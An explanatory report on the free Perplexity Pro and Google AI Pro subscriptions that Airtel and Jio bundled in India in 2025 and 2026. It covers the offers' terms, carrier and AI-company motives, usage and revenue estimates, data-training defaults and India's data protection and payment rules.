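# Free AI subscriptions from Airtel and Jio in India

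## What did Airtel and Jio offer, and why?

In 2025, India's two largest mobile carriers began giving customers paid AI subscriptions at no extra charge. Bharti Airtel started in July with a year of Perplexity Pro, the paid tier of an AI search service. Its larger rival, Reliance Jio, followed at the end of October with 18 months of Google AI Pro, a plan that raises the limits on Google's Gemini models and adds cloud storage. Airtel customers could claim their offer until 16 January 2026. Jio stopped giving the subscription to new prepaid customers in mid-November 2026, but those who had already claimed it could keep it for the rest of their term.

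Both offers were bundles, which are phone or broadband plans that a carrier sells with another company's service included at no extra charge. Indian customers were already used to bundles with video services. According to Inc42's *Airtel Rethinks Its Power Play With Perplexity Deal*, Airtel and Jio had spent the previous five years adding Netflix, Amazon Prime, Disney+ Hotstar and Zee5 to their plans.

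### The companies

Airtel (2025) counted 360 million customers in India across mobile, Wi-Fi and satellite television when it announced its offer. Jio had 506 million at the end of September 2025, according to Reliance Industries' *Consolidated Results for Quarter Ended 30th September, 2025* (2025), and 524 million six months later, according to Jio Platforms' *Jio Factsheet 2026* (2026). Jio is part of Jio Platforms, which belongs mostly to Reliance Industries, a conglomerate that also refines oil and runs shops. Google owns 7.73% of Jio Platforms, according to the draft prospectus that Jio Platforms filed in June 2026. Reliance Intelligence, Reliance's AI subsidiary, was Google's partner in the bundle.

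Perplexity is an American company founded in 2022. Its software searches the web and writes an answer with citations, instead of returning a list of links like an ordinary search engine. Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and the chat app that runs on them. Perplexity and Google each have a free tier, so the carriers were giving away higher limits and extra features.

Carriers judge a bundle largely by how it affects average revenue per user (ARPU) and churn. ARPU is a carrier's revenue divided by its number of customers, usually given per month. Churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period. In July to September 2025, the last full quarter before its AI offer, Jio had an ARPU of ₹211.4 and a monthly churn of 1.9%, according to the trade site TelecomLead.

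Jio's monthly churn of 1.9% means that about 9.6 million of its 506 million customers leave each month. If every customer were equally likely to leave, 29% of those present at the start would be gone after 18 months (1 − 0.981¹⁸ ≈ 0.29). The real share is probably lower, because some people switch often and most rarely do. If Jio could cut monthly churn by a tenth of a percentage point, it would keep about half a million more customers each month. At the average revenue per customer, each month's group would bring in about ₹107 million a month.

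### The two offers

On 17 July 2025, Airtel began offering all its Indian customers a free one-year Perplexity subscription, which they could claim through its account app, Airtel Thanks. The announcement set no minimum plan, so customers who had only satellite TV from Airtel also qualified. Airtel valued the subscription at ₹17,000, the price Perplexity charged. Subscribers got more of the longer "Pro" searches each day, a choice of models from other companies (GPT-4.1 and Claude at the time), image generation, file analysis and a research mode that works through many sources. Perplexity already had partnerships with T-Mobile in the United States and SoftBank in Japan. Airtel was its first carrier partner in India, and the deal was exclusive.

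Jio may have considered partnering with OpenAI before Google. In July, Inc42 relayed a report that Jio's parent, Reliance, was exploring ChatGPT subscriptions with OpenAI. On 30 October, Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025) announced a deal with Google. Eligible Jio customers would get 18 months of Google AI Pro, with a list value of ₹35,100. The plan then included higher limits on Gemini 2.5 Pro and on Google's image and video generators, fuller access to the study tool NotebookLM, and 2 terabytes of storage. The deal also covered cloud computing for businesses.

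Jio's conditions were much stricter than Airtel's. At first, only customers aged 18 to 25 could claim the offer. They also needed a prepaid or postpaid Unlimited 5G plan costing at least ₹349, and they kept the benefit only while they stayed on such a plan, according to Business Today's *Reliance, Google partner to offer free Gemini Pro AI access* (2025). Prepaid customers buy a fixed number of days in advance, called a recharge in India, while postpaid customers get a monthly bill. Someone already paying Google for the same AI subscription could switch to the free version when the paid term ended.

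Jio soon dropped the age limit. By 10 November, any Jio 5G user could claim the offer, according to *Google Gemini AI Pro Free Plan Now Available* (Priyadarshini, 2025). Deccan Herald's *Google AI Pro plan now available for free to all Jio subscribers* says the offer is open to "all age groups", but that seems to have meant all adults, since the Hindi-language newspaper Pratahkal (2026) still gave 18 as the minimum age a year later.

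Jio customers still needed an Unlimited 5G plan to qualify. Reliance had promised in October that the rollout would expand to "every Jio customer nationwide", but Google's announcement, *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI* (Woodward and Ben-Yair, 2025), limited the offer to eligible users on Unlimited 5G plans. TelecomLead put Jio's 5G users at 234 million in September 2025, or 46% of its customers. The rest would have needed a different plan, and in many cases a different phone, to claim the offer.

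| | Airtel: Perplexity Pro | Jio: Google AI Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | All mobile, Wi-Fi and satellite TV customers in India | Unlimited 5G customers, at first only those aged 18 to 25, then all adults |
| Free period | 12 months | 18 months |
| List value | ₹17,000 | ₹35,100 |
| Conditions | Claim in the Airtel Thanks app; no minimum plan | Claim in the MyJio app; stay on an Unlimited 5G plan of ₹349 or more |
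| Open to new claims | 17 July 2025 to 16 January 2026 | 30 October 2025 to mid-November 2026 (prepaid) |

### What followed

On 4 November 2025, five days after Jio's announcement, OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper paid tier, directly instead of through a carrier. The subscription then renews at ₹399 a month, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Within four months, three American companies had each offered a paid product for free in India, and a Jio customer with an eligible plan could have two of them at once.

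Jio then built its marketing around the Google subscription. It added Gemini 3 when Google released it in November 2025, and its three "Happy New Year 2026" prepaid plans had Gemini as their main attraction, according to Gizbot's *Reliance Jio Happy New Year 2026 Prepaid Plans Launched*. Airtel also gave the same 360 million customers a free year of Adobe Express Premium, a design tool for making posters, short videos and social media posts, with a list value of about ₹4,000, according to LexisNexis' *Airtel partners with Adobe to offer Express Premium access free*.

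In September 2026 Jio's plans also began to include the design tool Canva Pro Lite. At the end of that month, the Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) described a ₹719 plan that included 12 months of the tool, worth ₹1,590 at list price, alongside the Google benefits. Customers could get both for some weeks. Pratahkal still reported the Google offer as open on 29 October.

On 15 November, Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, reported that Jio had ended the free Google AI Pro subscription for prepaid users and replaced it with Canva Pro or Canva Pro Lite. A day later, Chouhan (2026), in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*, added that users who had already claimed the subscription would keep it for their 18 months, provided they stayed on an Unlimited 5G plan of ₹349 or more, a condition taken from Jio's list of questions and answers.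 On 23 November, Punjabi Jagran described the ₹999 plan as including video, Canva and 50 gigabytes of Jio cloud storage, and did not mention Google AI Pro.

It is less clear whether Jio ended the offer for postpaid customers. According to Punjabi Jagran, a ₹449 family plan, billed monthly, still included Google AI Pro on 30 September. The November reports concern prepaid plans, so they don't prove that Jio closed the offer to everybody.

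### What the carriers wanted

Both carriers publicly described the offers as a way to give people access to AI. Gopal Vittal, then Airtel's managing director, said he wanted to help customers "navigate the emerging trends in the digital world". Mukesh Ambani, Reliance's chairman, spoke of bringing intelligence services to 1.45 billion Indians. The commercial reasons have to be inferred from the terms of the offers and the state of the market.

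The most obvious reason is to keep customers from leaving. Aman Goel, a co-founder of the startup Greylabs AI, told Inc42 that Indian carriers could not keep raising prices and so had to compete on what they added to a plan. He argued that a free $200 subscription gives customers a compelling reason to stay. This is one entrepreneur's opinion, not carrier data, but it fits the terms of Jio's offer well, because customers who left Jio or let their plan lapse stood to lose the subscription. Airtel's offer could win goodwill and bring people into the Airtel Thanks app, but it gave customers a weaker reason to stay, because its announcement contained no comparable rule about staying on a plan.

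Jio's terms also pushed customers towards more expensive plans. In August 2025, between the two AI launches, Jio dropped its ₹249 prepaid plan with one gigabyte of data a day and Airtel scrapped a similar one, according to *Bad news for Jio, Airtel customers!* (2025). The cheapest plan that qualified for Google AI Pro cost ₹100 more than the one Jio had dropped, so the AI offer gave customers a further reason to move to a more expensive plan. Airtel's offer gave its customers no reason to upgrade, because it was the same on the cheapest and most expensive plans.

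Inc42 also presents AI as the successor to bundled video, a service that customers value highly and that costs the carrier little. Jio's plans only partly support this. Its ₹899 plan of September 2026 included Google AI Pro alongside the video service JioHotstar, but in November Jio dropped Google AI Pro and kept the video. It replaced Google AI Pro with Canva, which has a far lower list value, so Jio evidently did not think it needed a premium AI assistant to sell a prepaid plan.

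Jio may also have had investors in mind. The draft prospectus describes Jio Platforms as a "digital gateway" for Indians to emerging technologies, including AI, and lists AI assistants among its consumer products. Bajaj Broking's *Jio Platforms IPO* puts the share sale at up to ₹30,213 crore (about ₹302 billion) and gives 28 October 2026 as the proposed date for the stock market listing. Jio withdrew the Google offer within three weeks of that date. The withdrawal may have been connected to the listing, but the offer had also just passed its first anniversary, and Jio had added Canva to its plans a month before the listing, so it is unclear from the dates alone which of these mattered.

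Jio's ARPU and 5G customer numbers rose after the launch, but these totals don't measure the effect of the bundle. ARPU rose 1.2%, from ₹211.4 in the quarter before the offer to ₹214.0 in the figures for March 2026, and the number of 5G customers grew from 234 million to 268 million over the same six months. Jio's 5G base was already growing as people replaced their phones, and removing cheap plans would tend to raise ARPU with or without Gemini. The totals also combine people who claimed the subscription with people who never opened the MyJio banner. Measuring the effect would require comparing churn and spending among claimants with those of similar customers who did not claim. Even that comparison would overstate the offer's effect if customers who already meant to stay were more likely to claim. ARPU would be an even less reliable measure for Airtel, which did not tie its offer to a particular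 plan.

### What 18 months cost a Jio customer

Nearly every report of Jio's offer included the figure of ₹35,100, but a claimant had to spend much less. Jio's ₹899 plan lasted 90 days and included the Google subscription, according to Punjabi Jagran's *Jio ਦਾ 90 ਦਿਨਾਂ ਵਾਲਾ ਪਲਾਨ* (2026). Covering eighteen months, or about 547 days, would take seven recharges, for a total of ₹6,293. The ₹349 plan would cost slightly more, at ₹6,980 for 20 recharges, assuming it lasts 28 days, a common length for Indian prepaid plans.

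On these numbers, the free AI subscription was worth five times the phone service it came with. But the ₹6,293 also covered calls and data, so the additional cost of the subscription depends on what the customer would otherwise have bought. A customer who would have chosen the ₹899 plan anyway paid nothing more, while one who moved up from a cheaper plan paid the difference.

The ₹35,100 figure is 18 months at ₹1,950, the monthly price TelecomTalk gives for Google AI Pro bought on its own. That price is more than nine times Jio's average monthly revenue per customer. Very few Jio customers would have paid it, so the list value greatly overstates what most claimants saved. Some claimants could have had the plan free without Jio. Dogra (2025) pointed out in *Jio Users Get Free Google AI Pro Plan Worth Rs 35,000* that Google had made it free for Indian students in July 2025, and many of the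 18-to-25-year-olds whom Jio served first were surely students.

A list price also does not show what a subscription costs to provide. Inc42 cites unnamed industry estimates that a $200 Perplexity subscription might cost as little as $2 to provide. The estimate is loose because the cost depends on use. An unused subscription costs almost nothing, while someone who runs long research queries every day could cost far more than $2. Even at $2 each, 360 million active subscriptions would have cost $720 million. Airtel and Perplexity could afford to offer the subscription to everyone only if most people did not take it up, or if most of those who did used it lightly.

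By the same multiplication, Jio's offer would have had a list value of about ₹9.4 trillion if all 268 million of its 5G customers had claimed it. That is more than six times the revenue of Jio Platforms in the year to March 2026, and no company spent anything close to it. The real price of the bundles is whatever was paid between each carrier and its AI partner, which neither launch announcement disclosed.

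## What did Perplexity and Google gain from Indian users?

Perplexity gained millions of Indian users during its deal with Airtel, but little revenue that outsiders can see. Outside estimates put its monthly users in India at nearly 14 million in July 2026, about five times as many as before the offer. They put its revenue from Indian app stores that month at $156,000. Google's gain is harder to measure because Gemini was already popular in India before Jio began giving away the paid plan, and Google's agreement with Reliance also covered AI chips and business software.

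### Why give a paid product away?

India has many AI users, but few of them pay. Sensor Tower, an app analytics company, estimates that Indians made 16% of the world's 3.8 billion downloads of generative AI apps in 2025, up from about 10% in 2023, but accounted for less than 1% of spending in those apps (Rediff, *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025*, 2026). An Indian download therefore brought in less than a sixteenth of the worldwide average, so a company that stops charging in India gives up much less revenue than it would in the United States.

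The AI companies spoke mainly of access. Woodward and Ben-Yair, the two Google vice presidents who announced the Jio offer, wrote that they were excited to bring Google's most powerful models to more people across India. Pragya Misra, an OpenAI executive in India, called the free year of ChatGPT Go part of a "continued India-first commitment". Neither statement explained how the company would recover the cost of its giveaway. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity did not answer questions from the BBC or Reuters, so analysts have had to infer their commercial motives.

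Tarun Pathak of the market research firm Counterpoint Research thinks the companies want people to get into the habit of using their AI tools before they have to pay. He said in the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians* that India offered "scale and a young audience", while China restricts foreign technology companies. He argued that even 5% of free users becoming subscribers would be a significant number. Jio started with 18-to-25-year-olds, which fits this account because most Indian users of AI apps are under 35.

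Carriers also offer cheap distribution. A young company would normally have to advertise to reach hundreds of millions of people, but Airtel could put Perplexity in Airtel Thanks, which Sensor Tower's *State of India Mobile App Market 2026* (2026) ranks as the 15th most downloaded app in India in 2025. Inc42 points out that video services had already used carrier bundles to find Indian customers at low cost.

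Perplexity needed help with distribution more than Google did. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the digital policy publication MediaNama, wrote in an article carried by Scroll.in that Perplexity was less well known than Gemini or ChatGPT and had no equivalent of WhatsApp, through which Meta distributes its assistant. He expected the Airtel deal to increase Perplexity's usage and, more importantly, to ensure that it "remains in the game and can raise more money". Pahwa noted that Perplexity's valuation had risen after the offer began, but Indian users may not have caused the rise, since investors were paying more for many AI companies in 2025.

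The deal changed the usage figures Perplexity could show investors. India's share of its daily users worldwide rose from 7% in 2024 to more than a third in December 2025, according to Sensor Tower data in Reuters' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025). If the number of daily users outside India had stayed constant, that shift would have raised Perplexity's worldwide total by about 39% (0.93 ÷ 0.667 ≈ 1.39).

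Five analysts also told Reuters that the companies wanted conversations in India's many languages and dialects as training data. The analysts were again inferring motive, which is separate from what each company's privacy terms allow.

### How the estimates work

Perplexity and Google have published little about their Indian users, so most of the available numbers come from two app analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures. Neither firm has access to an app maker's full accounts. Such firms typically collect actual figures from some developers and from samples of phone users, and use them to estimate the rest.

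Sensor Tower estimates downloads and in-app revenue from Apple's App Store and Google Play. Its estimates leave out payments through a developer's own website, advertising revenue and sales in other Android app stores. Its revenue figures are normally gross, so they include the commission kept by Apple or Google, whereas the Appfigures figures below are net of that commission.

Sensor Tower's download count also excludes repeat downloads and preinstalled apps. Gemini comes installed on many Android phones, so a person can start using it without adding to the count.

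User numbers can also differ widely. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly active users (people who open the app at least once a month) worldwide in May 2026, according to The American Bazaar. Two months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure of 950 million, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). Gemini was growing, but probably not by 44% in two months, so the two companies must have been counting differently. The Indian estimates are therefore more useful for following one company's trend than for establishing exact user numbers.

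### Perplexity's users and revenue in India

In August 2026, TechCrunch published the fullest set of estimates for Perplexity in *Perplexity's free AI offer left it with millions more users in India*.

| Perplexity in India | Before the offer | While claims were open | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads (Sensor Tower) | – | 56 million in seven months | – |
| Monthly active users (Sensor Tower) | About 2.6 million, first half of 2025 | 22 million, October 2025 | Nearly 14 million, July 2026 |
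| Revenue compared with the claim period (Sensor Tower) | – | Baseline | About 60% higher, February to mid-August 2026 |
| Net mobile revenue per month (Appfigures) | $34,000, January 2025 | – | $156,000, July 2026 |

The seven months run from July 2025 to January 2026, when Airtel customers could claim the subscription. Downloads peaked at more than 20 million in October, according to a report by the brokerage BofA Securities described in Daily Excelsior's *Growing ChatGPT, Perplexity use makes India largest LLM market in the world*. That was over a third of the seven-month total.

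The 56 million downloads equal about 16% of Airtel's 360 million customers, but this figure doesn't measure the share who claimed the offer. Some people who downloaded the app were not Airtel customers, and some Airtel customers may have used the subscription only in a web browser.

Airtel's offer probably caused most of the growth. Perplexity's monthly users rose more than eightfold within months of the launch, and the company had no other Indian promotion of comparable size. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because Indians were taking up AI apps of every kind. Sensor Tower estimates that downloads of generative AI apps in India tripled in 2025.

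Perplexity then lost about 8 million monthly users between October 2025 and July 2026. Millions of people apparently tried it and stopped opening it while it was free to them, so the price cannot explain most of this loss. Airtel's first customers claimed their free year on 17 July 2025, which means nobody's year ended before the middle of July 2026, and anyone who joined at the October peak had three months left at that point. In July 2026, Perplexity still had about 11 million more monthly users than in early 2025.

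Sensor Tower estimated a 60% increase in revenue for February to mid-August 2026. Free users who started paying could have contributed only in the last month of that period, because no free year had ended before then. A simpler explanation is that the offer had held revenue down. While claims were open, Airtel customers who wanted Perplexity Pro had no reason to buy it, but from 17 January new users had to pay.

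Dividing July's revenue by July's users shows how little Perplexity earned from each of them:

$156,000 ÷ 14,000,000 ≈ $0.011, or about one US cent per user per month.

This calculation takes revenue from Appfigures and users from Sensor Tower, so an error in either would change the result. The user count also includes many people whose free year was still running. But even a large error would leave the result at a few cents. If each paying user brought in a twelfth of the $200 annual price, $156,000 would represent about 9,400 people. Allowing for the app stores' commission would raise that number somewhat, but it would still be fewer than one user in a thousand. Pathak's 5% would mean 700,000 subscribers and, at the same price, about $11.7 million a month.

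Perplexity's revenue per Indian user does not seem to have improved since before the offer. Its Indian app revenue was $34,000 in January 2025, or 1.3 cents per user based on the average of about 2.6 million monthly users in the first half of that year. Revenue grew 4.6 times over the next 18 months, and the number of users grew by roughly as much.

India also supplied very little of Perplexity's revenue. Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (2026) estimates that the company was earning revenue at a rate of $500 million a year in April 2026 and had about 100 million monthly users. On these figures, India supplied about 14% of the users but less than 0.4% of the revenue. India's true share of revenue is higher, because the Appfigures estimate for India counts only sales through mobile apps, while Sacra's estimate covers all of the company's revenue. But it would have to be almost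 40 times higher to match India's share of users.

These numbers leave out payments on Perplexity's website, which is their largest known gap. None of the estimates tracks former Airtel customers as a separate group, either. The 14 million users in July 2026 include people still in their free year, people who never had one and perhaps a few whose year had just ended.

The estimates also can't separate people who chose to pay from people who forgot to cancel, since both produce the same charge. Perplexity could separate them fairly well by checking whether people who paid after their free year kept using Pro features and accepted a second charge. The free year would have ended around October 2026 for the largest group of claimants, two months after these estimates end.

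According to Sacra, Perplexity gave up on advertising and the mass consumer market in February 2026, a month after Airtel closed the offer. Companies usually earn money from people who won't subscribe by showing them ads. Without ads, a casual user in India was worth little to Perplexity except as a possible future subscriber, a source of data or part of the user total it showed investors.

### Did Jio bring Gemini more users?

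Gemini was becoming popular in India more than a month before Jio gave anyone Google AI Pro. In September 2025, according to NDTV, it reached the top of both Apple's and Google's app stores there after Google released Nano Banana, an image editor that could turn ordinary photos into vintage portraits or 3D figures. Users could make up to 100 images a day for free.

After the Jio launch, Gemini's daily users in India rose 15%, to 17 million in the second week of December 2025, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Reuters. That works out to a gain of about 2.2 million users, from about 14.8 million. The gain is equivalent to less than 1% of Jio's 234 million 5G customers at the time.

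Gemini's monthly users worldwide also rose 15%, from 650 million to 750 million, between Google's last two quarterly reports of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The comparison is rough, because this figure tracks monthly users over a quarter and the Indian one tracks daily users over about six weeks. Still, if Jio had transformed demand for Gemini, growth in India should have stood out more.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, places the whole 15% rise in November. Google also released Gemini 3 that month, which may have attracted users with or without the Jio offer, and OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free, which may have drawn some away. Without the Jio offer, Gemini might have grown more slowly or even lost users, so the offer's effect could be smaller or larger than 15%.

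User counts would also miss any increase in use among existing users. A Jio customer who already used the free version of Gemini might use it far more after claiming Google AI Pro, but would still count as one user. Like Jio's ARPU, these national totals cannot isolate the effect of the bundle.

By the end of 2025, Gemini had many occasional users in India but a much smaller daily audience than ChatGPT. BofA Securities counted 105 million monthly users for Gemini and 145 million for ChatGPT, while Sensor Tower counted 17 million daily users for Gemini and 73 million for ChatGPT. In November, 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened the app on a given day, compared with 20% for Perplexity and 14% for Gemini. If the bundles were meant to get people into the habit of using the apps, Perplexity and Gemini had made less progress than ChatGPT, which reached its users without a carrier.

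ChatGPT's growth in India was not all due to free access. Its daily users there increased sevenfold in the year to December 2025, but OpenAI had been offering a free year of ChatGPT Go for only the last few weeks of that period.

Nobody can yet know how many Jio customers will pay Google when their free subscriptions end. The first customers claimed their 18 months on 30 October 2025, so their free period will run until the end of April 2027. ChatGPT Go's first free years ended in November 2026, according to Business Today, so OpenAI will learn several months before Google how many Indian users stay once they have to pay.

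### Where Indian users spent money

Indians spent $48.4 million in generative AI apps in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024, according to *State of India Mobile App Market 2026*. That was about 8 cents for each of the year's 601.5 million downloads. Spending then fell as the free offers spread. The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* reports that in-app purchases fell 22% in November and 18% in December. ChatGPT's Indian revenue fell 33% and 32% in those months, after OpenAI stopped charging for Go. When an AI company gives away a subscription, it loses some of its paying customers, and OpenAI lost them immediately.

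ChatGPT nonetheless kept more than 60% of India's AI app revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, ChatGPT and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, together reportedly took 83%, leaving 17% for Gemini, Perplexity and every other AI app. Neither carrier bundled Claude, so its sales suggest that some Indians will pay for an assistant even when others are free.

However, the 83% figure is weak evidence that the bundles failed, because most people who had claimed Perplexity Pro or Google AI Pro were still in their free period that quarter. Google's share also depends on how analysts classify its products. Sensor Tower lists Google One, a subscription service, as a cloud storage app. It was the highest-earning app in India in 2025, and its category, utilities and productivity, earned $200.2 million, four times as much as generative AI. Google AI Pro combines Gemini with 2 terabytes of storage, so some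 of what Indians pay for Gemini is probably counted under Google One instead of AI.

Cloud storage gives Google a second way to profit from a former Jio customer. Someone with little interest in a better chatbot may still pay to store photos and phone backups, whereas Perplexity has to persuade people to pay for AI search.

### Google's cloud and business agreement

Google also expected to sell to Indian businesses through Reliance. In October 2025, Reliance Industries announced two agreements in addition to the consumer offer.

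One possible gain for Google involved its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs for training and running AI models. Reliance Intelligence became a partner of Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, and agreed to give more Indian organisations access to these chips. Reliance was planning data centres that would draw several gigawatts of power. A partner of that size could help Google win Indian customers who might otherwise rent chips from Nvidia, the market leader.

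Under the other agreement, Reliance Intelligence would help sell Gemini Enterprise, a platform where a company's employees can create, share and run AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Reliance would also build ready-made agents and offer them on the platform. The agreement gave Google a seller with connections across Indian business.

These agreements could bring in money sooner than the consumer offer, because the 18 free months do not apply to business customers. They may also help explain why Google was willing to give so much away, though this is an inference. The announcement did not make any part of the partnership conditional on another, and it gave no prices, number of chips or sales targets, so the value of the business agreements to Google is unknown. Perplexity had no chips or cloud computing to sell through Airtel, and its return depended much more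 on what people did after claiming the subscription.

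## What happens to users' data, and how easily can they leave?

Customers' conversations go to Perplexity or Google, and the instructions for claiming the offers don't mention any way for Airtel or Jio to read them. Both AI companies train on conversations by default, but users can opt out. Leaving was fairly easy for Airtel customers, although Perplexity made them add a bank card partway through the free year. Jio customers have more to lose, because their subscription depends on their phone plan and includes storage they may fill with photos and backups.

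### From the carrier's app to an AI account

An Airtel customer logged in to Airtel Thanks with a mobile number, claimed the offer and then set up a Perplexity account. They could use any email address, Google account or Apple account, according to Perplexity's *Airtel Promotion Frequently Asked Questions*. A Jio customer logged in to MyJio, tapped a banner and signed in with a Google account (Jio, 2025). Many people would already use that account for email and photos, so Google could connect the Jio offer to years of existing data.

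| Step | What the carrier learns | What the AI company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which phone number claimed the offer | Which account claimed it, and through which carrier |
| Adding a card (Perplexity) | Nothing from this step | That the customer has a valid card |
| Use | Which service the phone contacts, when, and how much data it uses | Questions, uploaded files and answers |
| End of the free period | Whether the customer kept an eligible plan (Jio) | Whether the customer pays |

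The carrier's part in the third row reflects the fact that Perplexity and Gemini encrypt the connection between the phone and their servers. A carrier can therefore normally see that a customer is using the service, but not what the customer asks. If the customer is using another provider's Wi-Fi, the carrier can't see either.

The companies must still share some information. Jio allowed one claim per phone number and required customers to stay on an eligible plan, so it presumably tells Google when someone stops qualifying, though a simple yes or no would be enough. The offer pages don't list what the companies actually exchange.

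### Training on conversations

Perplexity trains on data from its Free, Pro and Max users by default, but never on data from its business customers. Users can opt out by switching off "AI data retention" in their account preferences. Opting out applies only to data collected afterwards, so an Airtel customer who opts out after six months cannot withdraw their earlier searches from training.

According to the British consumer group Which?, the data involved includes users' questions, uploaded files and Perplexity's answers. The group recommends Incognito mode for searches that users don't want linked to their accounts.

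Perplexity does not sell personal data but shares some with companies that handle payments, email and customer support, according to a Perplexity help page by Gomez. Perplexity has agreements that stop OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply some of its models, from training on its business customers' data, but its help page does not extend that promise to consumers.

Under its Gemini privacy notice, Google also trained on adults' chats by default when Jio's offer began. The setting, called Keep Activity, worked the same way for free and paying users with personal accounts. Human reviewers read some conversations, and Google could keep those for up to three years even if the user deleted the chat. Turning the setting off stopped Google from training on future chats, but the user also lost the saved chat history. Opting out was therefore less convenient in Gemini than in Perplexity, where it leaves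 the main features unchanged. Even after a user opted out, Google held new chats for up to 72 hours to run the service.

Jio's *Pro plan of Google Gemini* answers customers' questions about age, plans and storage but does not mention AI training or how to opt out of it. When Jio launched the offer, CIOL's *Jio Targets Young Users With Free 18-Month Google AI Pro Access* argued that clear information on both would matter.

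### Do users pay with their data?

Some commentators argue that Indian users are exchanging their data for these subscriptions. The marketing publication Storyboard18 wrote that the Airtel deal gave Perplexity access to "one of the largest data farms in the world". The technology site CIOL expected millions of queries from Airtel customers to improve Perplexity's algorithms, and the analysts who spoke to Reuters made a similar argument about Indian languages. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, also denies that the offers are philanthropy, but emphasises the chance to capture a market without a strong Indian competitor.

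The companies' terms are evidence against the strict version of this claim. An Airtel customer could take the free year, opt out of training on their data on the first day and lose no features. Someone who paid the full ₹17,000 got the same default setting, so Perplexity was not taking data from Airtel customers in exchange for something that others bought with money alone.

But the critics are probably right that the offers gave the companies more data. People rarely change default settings, and higher limits encourage them to ask more questions and upload more files. Perplexity does not appear to have published the share of its new Indian users who opted out, which would show how much usable data it gained.

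### India's data protection law

India passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but its main duties do not yet apply. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 and set a three-stage timetable. The provisions creating the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose fines, took effect immediately. The provisions for consent managers, which are companies that help people give and withdraw permissions, followed in November 2026. The duties on notice, consent, security, children's data and erasure start in mid-May 2027.

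The bundles will therefore run mostly before the new law's main duties begin. The last Airtel customers claimed their free year in January 2026, so all of Airtel's free subscriptions will have ended by then. Jio's first free subscriptions will expire about two weeks before the duties begin, but customers who claimed in November 2026 will still have a year left at that point.

Until then, India relies on older rules under its Information Technology Act. These require consent to collect sensitive data such as passwords, financial details and health records, but give much less protection to the ordinary questions people type into a chatbot.

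The new Act will require consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", and given through a clear action. A company will have to tell people which data it wants and why, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. A training setting that is on by default seems a poor fit for these requirements. Perplexity and Google could ask users for consent again, or argue that users consented when they signed up. The Act also allows some uses without consent, such as when a person volunteers data for a stated purpose and does not object, but it is unclear whether training a model could qualify.

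A company that collected people's data with consent before the duties began will have to send them a notice, but it can keep using the data until they withdraw consent. People will also gain a right to have their data erased, though this may be difficult to apply to a model already trained on their conversations.

The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. Companies will generally need a parent's verifiable consent to process a child's data, and they cannot track children or target advertising at them. Jio limited its offer to adults, although a parent may hold the SIM that a teenager uses. Google lets people use the Gemini app from age 13 or the minimum age in their country, but several other Google AI Pro features are limited to those 18 and over. The eligibility list for Perplexity's Airtel offer had no age limit, though Perplexity's general terms also applied.

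Indian users' conversations can go to servers in the United States. The Act permits transfers abroad unless the government restricts them, and the rules allow the government to make some large companies keep specified data in India.

### Perplexity's card requirement

Airtel customers did not need a card when the offer began in July 2025. In December, Perplexity began asking them for one by email, according to Business Today's *Need more free Perplexity Pro?* (2025). Padmanabhan (2026) wrote in *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file* that the change left users "confused and angry" because they had signed up expecting a full free year.

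The requirement seems to have come from Perplexity rather than Airtel. Padmanabhan describes it as part of new global billing rules, and the British carrier O2 told its customers that Perplexity would require a payment method from 5 March 2026.

If customers didn't add a card within a week of the notice, Perplexity paused the promotion and moved them to its free tier, according to Turner in *Why is my subscription Paused?*. They could restore Pro by adding a card, but they did not get the missed days back, so someone who waited two months received only ten of the promised twelve months. From 17 July 2026, customers could also lose Pro because their free year had ended, and adding a card would not then bring back the free subscription.

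Perplexity said it asked for a card to verify accounts. This can make it harder for one person to claim many free accounts, but it also sets up the account for automatic payment. In India, Perplexity accepted only Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards. That excluded people whose only card was from RuPay, the domestic network that serves many basic bank accounts, and people who paid through UPI, India's widely used phone payment system.

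Perplexity's requirement may conflict with Indian consumer rules. In 2023 the Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines against dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they did not intend to make. One of these, the "subscription trap", includes hiding the way to cancel and forcing users to give payment details or authorise automatic payments to get a free subscription. Perplexity's requirement closely matches the second practice. Perplexity could reply that it was checking accounts and charged nothing during the free year, but it is unclear whether the authority would accept this.

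### What happens when the free year ends?

Voice&Data's *Airtel wraps up Perplexity Pro deal, rolls out new benefit* warned that Perplexity Pro could renew at full price for customers who had entered billing details. To avoid the charge, they had to cancel in their Perplexity account's subscription settings before the renewal date.

People who already paid for Perplexity through Apple or Google had to turn off auto-renewal there before the free year could start. Otherwise, they would keep paying for their existing subscription.

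India's rules on recurring card payments give some protection to customers who forget to cancel. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, requires cardholders to approve a recurring payment with an extra security check, such as a one-time password, when they set it up. The bank that issued the card must then notify them at least 24 hours before each charge and let them opt out. Later payments don't need another security check if they are within a limit, which the central bank raised to ₹15,000 in 2022.

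A yearly Perplexity renewal at the list price of ₹17,000 would exceed that limit, so the customer would have to approve it. A monthly payment would fall below the limit and could go through without approval once the customer had been notified. The risk of an unwanted charge therefore depends on whether Perplexity renews these accounts yearly or monthly.

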